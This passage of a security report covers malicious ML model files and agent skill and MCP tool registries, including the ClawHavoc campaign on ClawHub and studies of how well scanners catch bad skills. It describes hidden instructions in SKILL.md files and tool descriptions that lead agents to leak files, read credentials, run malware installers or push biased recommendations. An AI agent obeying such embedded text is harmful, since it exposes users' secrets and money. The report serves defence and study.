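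In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, the industry body that hosts PyTorch, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). This may make it easier for PyTorch to adopt safetensors as its default format, which would reduce the risk more than further warnings about pickle.

### Loading in an isolated environment

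If a restricted loader rejects a model that someone needs, they can load it in a container or virtual machine with no network connection or credentials. When Qin and colleagues checked suspected pickle files from Hugging Face, they opened the PyTorch ones in an isolated container.

The user can go further by saving the weights as safetensors inside the isolated machine, copying out only the new file and deleting the machine. This also removes payloads that wait until someone uses the model, because safetensors cannot store them. A payload could alter the weights before the user saves them, but the publisher could have done that before uploading. The method works only if the user has trustworthy code for the model's architecture.

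Monitoring an isolated model reveals more about its behavior than isolation alone. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* presents RE-MOAT, a program that records a model's requests to the operating system and compares them with a list of expected ones. Reading the model file is normal during loading, for instance, but connecting to a server is not. Models built with the same framework make such similar requests that each list needs only 4 to 21 entries. The researchers compiled the lists from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked the entries by hand.

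RE-MOAT monitors the model from outside the framework. A malicious model could switch off Keras's safe mode by calling Keras's own functions, and a monitor inside Keras might be just as vulnerable.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks based on known vulnerabilities, and the researchers found no false alarms among 77,974 models from Hugging Face. Monitoring added at most a few seconds per model on a laptop. But RE-MOAT records suspicious requests without blocking them, so the payload runs and the user still needs an isolated machine. It would also miss a payload that stays inactive during the test.

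### What each measure leaves open

Safetensors gives the strongest protection against code in a model file, and isolation covers the most kinds of attack. None of the measures prevents a backdoor in the weights from affecting the model's answers. In this table, "limited" means that malicious code can still run but can reach only what is inside the isolated environment:

| Measure | Code in a pickle file | Code in a Keras file | Python files in the repository | Harmful chat template | Backdoored weights |
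|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading only safetensors weights | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Weights-only mode in an up-to-date PyTorch | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Keras safe mode | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open | Open |
| PickleBall | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Isolated loading | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited only if the model and any agent using it stay isolated | Open |

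## Do registries of agent skills and tools share these weaknesses?

Registries of agent skills and tools share most of the weaknesses of model hubs, including look-alike names, stolen accounts and unreliable scanners. An attacker can also write the harmful part in ordinary English. Safetensors protects users by keeping instructions out of a model file, but the same approach can't protect agent skills because they consist mainly of instructions.

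### Skills and tool servers

An agent skill is a folder that tells an AI agent how to do a task. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, contains a name, a description and instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, it reads the instructions and can run the scripts with its own permissions, which are often the same as the user's. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising tables of data that can leak the user's file without any code of its own, because its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside website for "validation".

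Agents can also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools, such as a database search, with a written description of each. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, explain how a desktop assistant uses one:

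1. The assistant collects the descriptions from every connected server and sends them to the language model with the user's request.
2. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The assistant runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.

A malicious server can hide an instruction in a tool's description, such as one to read a credentials file before using the tool. The model may follow the instruction, and the assistant doesn't independently check the model's choice. This can happen even if the server's code is harmless.

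Malicious skills usually attack through written instructions to the agent. The closest equivalent among model files is GGUF models whose chat templates instruct coding agents. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in the `SKILL.md` instruction file and 8.5% in program code. A quarter of the elements involved downloading and running outside code, so the text often leads to an ordinary malicious program.

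### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. People connect it to their email, calendars and messages, and add skills from a public registry called ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill there.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company, carried it out with the help of an OpenClaw agent. The agent had been installing new skills regularly, and nobody knew who was checking them. The audit found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

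The skills had professional-looking documentation and offered things people wanted, such as cryptocurrency trackers (111 skills) and YouTube tools (57). Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's. The documentation listed a program called `openclaw-agent` under "Prerequisites".

Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't scan. It contained a program that recorded keystrokes. Mac users were told to copy a script from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal, the Mac's tool for typed commands. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys for servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. A user could follow these steps, or an agent with permission to run commands could do so for them.

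The other six skills used different methods. Two contained a working search tool for a betting site, with a line deep in the code that opened a reverse shell whenever someone searched. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824 malicious skills. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 published by one account. The two teams may have counted removed or repeated skills differently.

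All these numbers exaggerate the variety of the attacks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from this collection, only 193 skills remained.

Before agent skills existed, attackers used a method similar to ClawHavoc's, presenting malicious code as something an add-on needed. ComfyUI is a program in which people build image generators from blocks called nodes, and anyone can write custom nodes in Python. In June 2024, users discovered that a custom node called `ComfyUI_LLMVISION` was stealing browser passwords and payment card details. The node was advertised as a way to connect ComfyUI to language models, and users who installed its required packages got altered versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries.

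### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's creator responded within days by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Later that month, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would send every new skill to VirusTotal, which also uses a language model to examine the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. These rules are stricter than Hugging Face's, which leave most flagged files available.

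OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans would not catch everything, because a harmful instruction written in plain language doesn't match a virus signature. Unit 42 then found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the ClawHavoc method with a new server and a different password-stealing program. A third hid its command at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners.

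The remaining two caused harm through their instructions to agents. One, `money-radar`, presented itself as a financial adviser. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without changing the skill. The other, `letssendit`, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

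In June, ClawHub added a scanner from Nvidia called SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. An AI system called ClawScan now gives a final verdict based on the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own rules. Each skill also has a "Skill Card" that records its publisher, origin and abilities, and ClawHub says it verifies this information itself.

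The scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. OpenClaw reported that only 468 of 67,453 skills were flagged by all three. ClawScan classed 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. These numbers don't show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawScan sees the scanners' results before it decides.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides a more independent check of ClawHub's scanners. Two people labelled 180 skills without seeing any scan results, and decided which ones needed human review. Of the three scanners ClawHub used at the time, the one based on a language model caught 61% of those skills, VirusTotal caught 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. Human reviewers could not easily catch what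 the scanners missed, since ClawHub nearly doubled to 65,175 skills in the three months to June.

### How many skills are malicious?

Early counts from ClawHub were much higher than those from broader samples:

| Source | Skills examined | How it identified malicious skills | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All of ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Audit, with each finding validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
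| Liu and colleagues | Two registries that list skills from GitHub, January 2026 | Pattern search, test runs and manual review | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | Seven registries, without duplicates | Automatic scan and manual review | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% |
| OpenClaw | Latest versions on ClawHub, published in June 2026 | ClawScan's verdict | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% |

ClawHub's share fell partly because the registry removed the ClawHavoc skills and grew more than twentyfold, but Koi and ClawScan also used different methods.

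Liu and colleagues narrowed their sample to 4,287 suspicious skills and ran each one in a container with fake credentials. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker had published more than half of the 157.

The true number could be lower or higher. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the 157 skills and found clear malicious intent in only 95. They classed 34 as benign and the rest as uncertain or merely risky. But Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test. Some of those skills may be malicious too.

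Even so, malicious skills appear to be several times as common as malicious models, which made up about 0.03% to 0.04% of models in the two 2026 studies. Obvious theft is also far more common among the malicious skills, whereas many of the malicious models were demonstrations.

Much larger percentages usually include careless code or unconfirmed warnings. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and The Next Web (2026) reports flaws in 36% of skills. A flawed skill can endanger its user, for example by letting a stranger's web page control a command, but its author may have meant no harm. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that ClawHub's own signals marked more than 30% of 26,502 skills as suspicious or malicious. That figure measures how often the registry issues warnings.

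The evidence on tool servers is thinner. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries and scanned those from four. They found 833 servers with exploitable flaws but only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 publicly reachable servers in July and reported "tool poisoning", meaning manipulative tool descriptions, in 47 (11%). However, the researchers tested only servers they could find and reach, and a manipulative description does not prove intent.

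### Which defences still work?

Rule-based scanners do badly at detecting attacks written in natural language. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rules raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. On a set of attacks written mostly in natural language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% using rules alone and 96.8% with a language model.

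Scanners that use language models make different mistakes. The most accurate one, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. In many of the misses, it detected the harmful instruction but still rated the skill safe, most often because the skill contained no code to carry it out. If 0.3% of a registry's skills were malicious, only about 1 in 24 of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

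As with `getattr` in model files, the same action in a skill can be legitimate or harmful. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent a secret key to an outside service, but that service had issued the key and needed it to identify the user.

Signing and pinning work as well for text as for model weights. Pinning would help against the attackers described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026), who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. But neither measure covers a web page that the skill tells the agent to read. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a security company's skill passed every check, and the company then replaced the content of the page the skill linked to.

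A valid signature on one file also doesn't show that the rest of a skill is safe. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes skills that included a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded the attacker's code from the same folder. One of these skills was still on the registry skills.sh in late November, with passing results from three security audits.

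**Publisher verification.** Checking who owns an account works equally well for code and text. This could have made publishing hundreds of skills from a few new accounts harder, and it helps against impersonation. In June, researchers found 23 ClawHub listings under official-looking names such as `@OpenClaw/`, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. They found no evidence of malicious code in the listings, but ClawHub removed them and tightened its naming rules. Verification would not have stopped the attacker behind the fake coding skills from using a stolen token to add the malicious files to 20 real developers' repositories.

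Assistants that use MCP normally ask the user before running a tool. This helps when a request looks out of place, such as a weather tool's request to read a password file. It helps much less when a skill has already given a convincing reason for the request, as the ClawHavoc skills did with their prerequisites. Biased advice may not require permission. Li and Gao note that assistants can also run tools without asking, and that some hide the details of each call unless the user expands them.

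Isolating an agent in a container limits attacks through text as well as attacks through code. But many people use agents because they can read email, manage files or spend money, and a malicious instruction can misuse whatever access the agent has. A container also doesn't protect users who follow the instructions themselves. Anyone who pasted the ClawHavoc script into their own Terminal ran it outside the agent's container.

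Network rules can still stop some attacks that rely on language. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with its documentation. Blocking the publisher's website would have cut `money-radar` off from its product list, but it would not have stopped a skill with the same biased recommendations written into `SKILL.md`.
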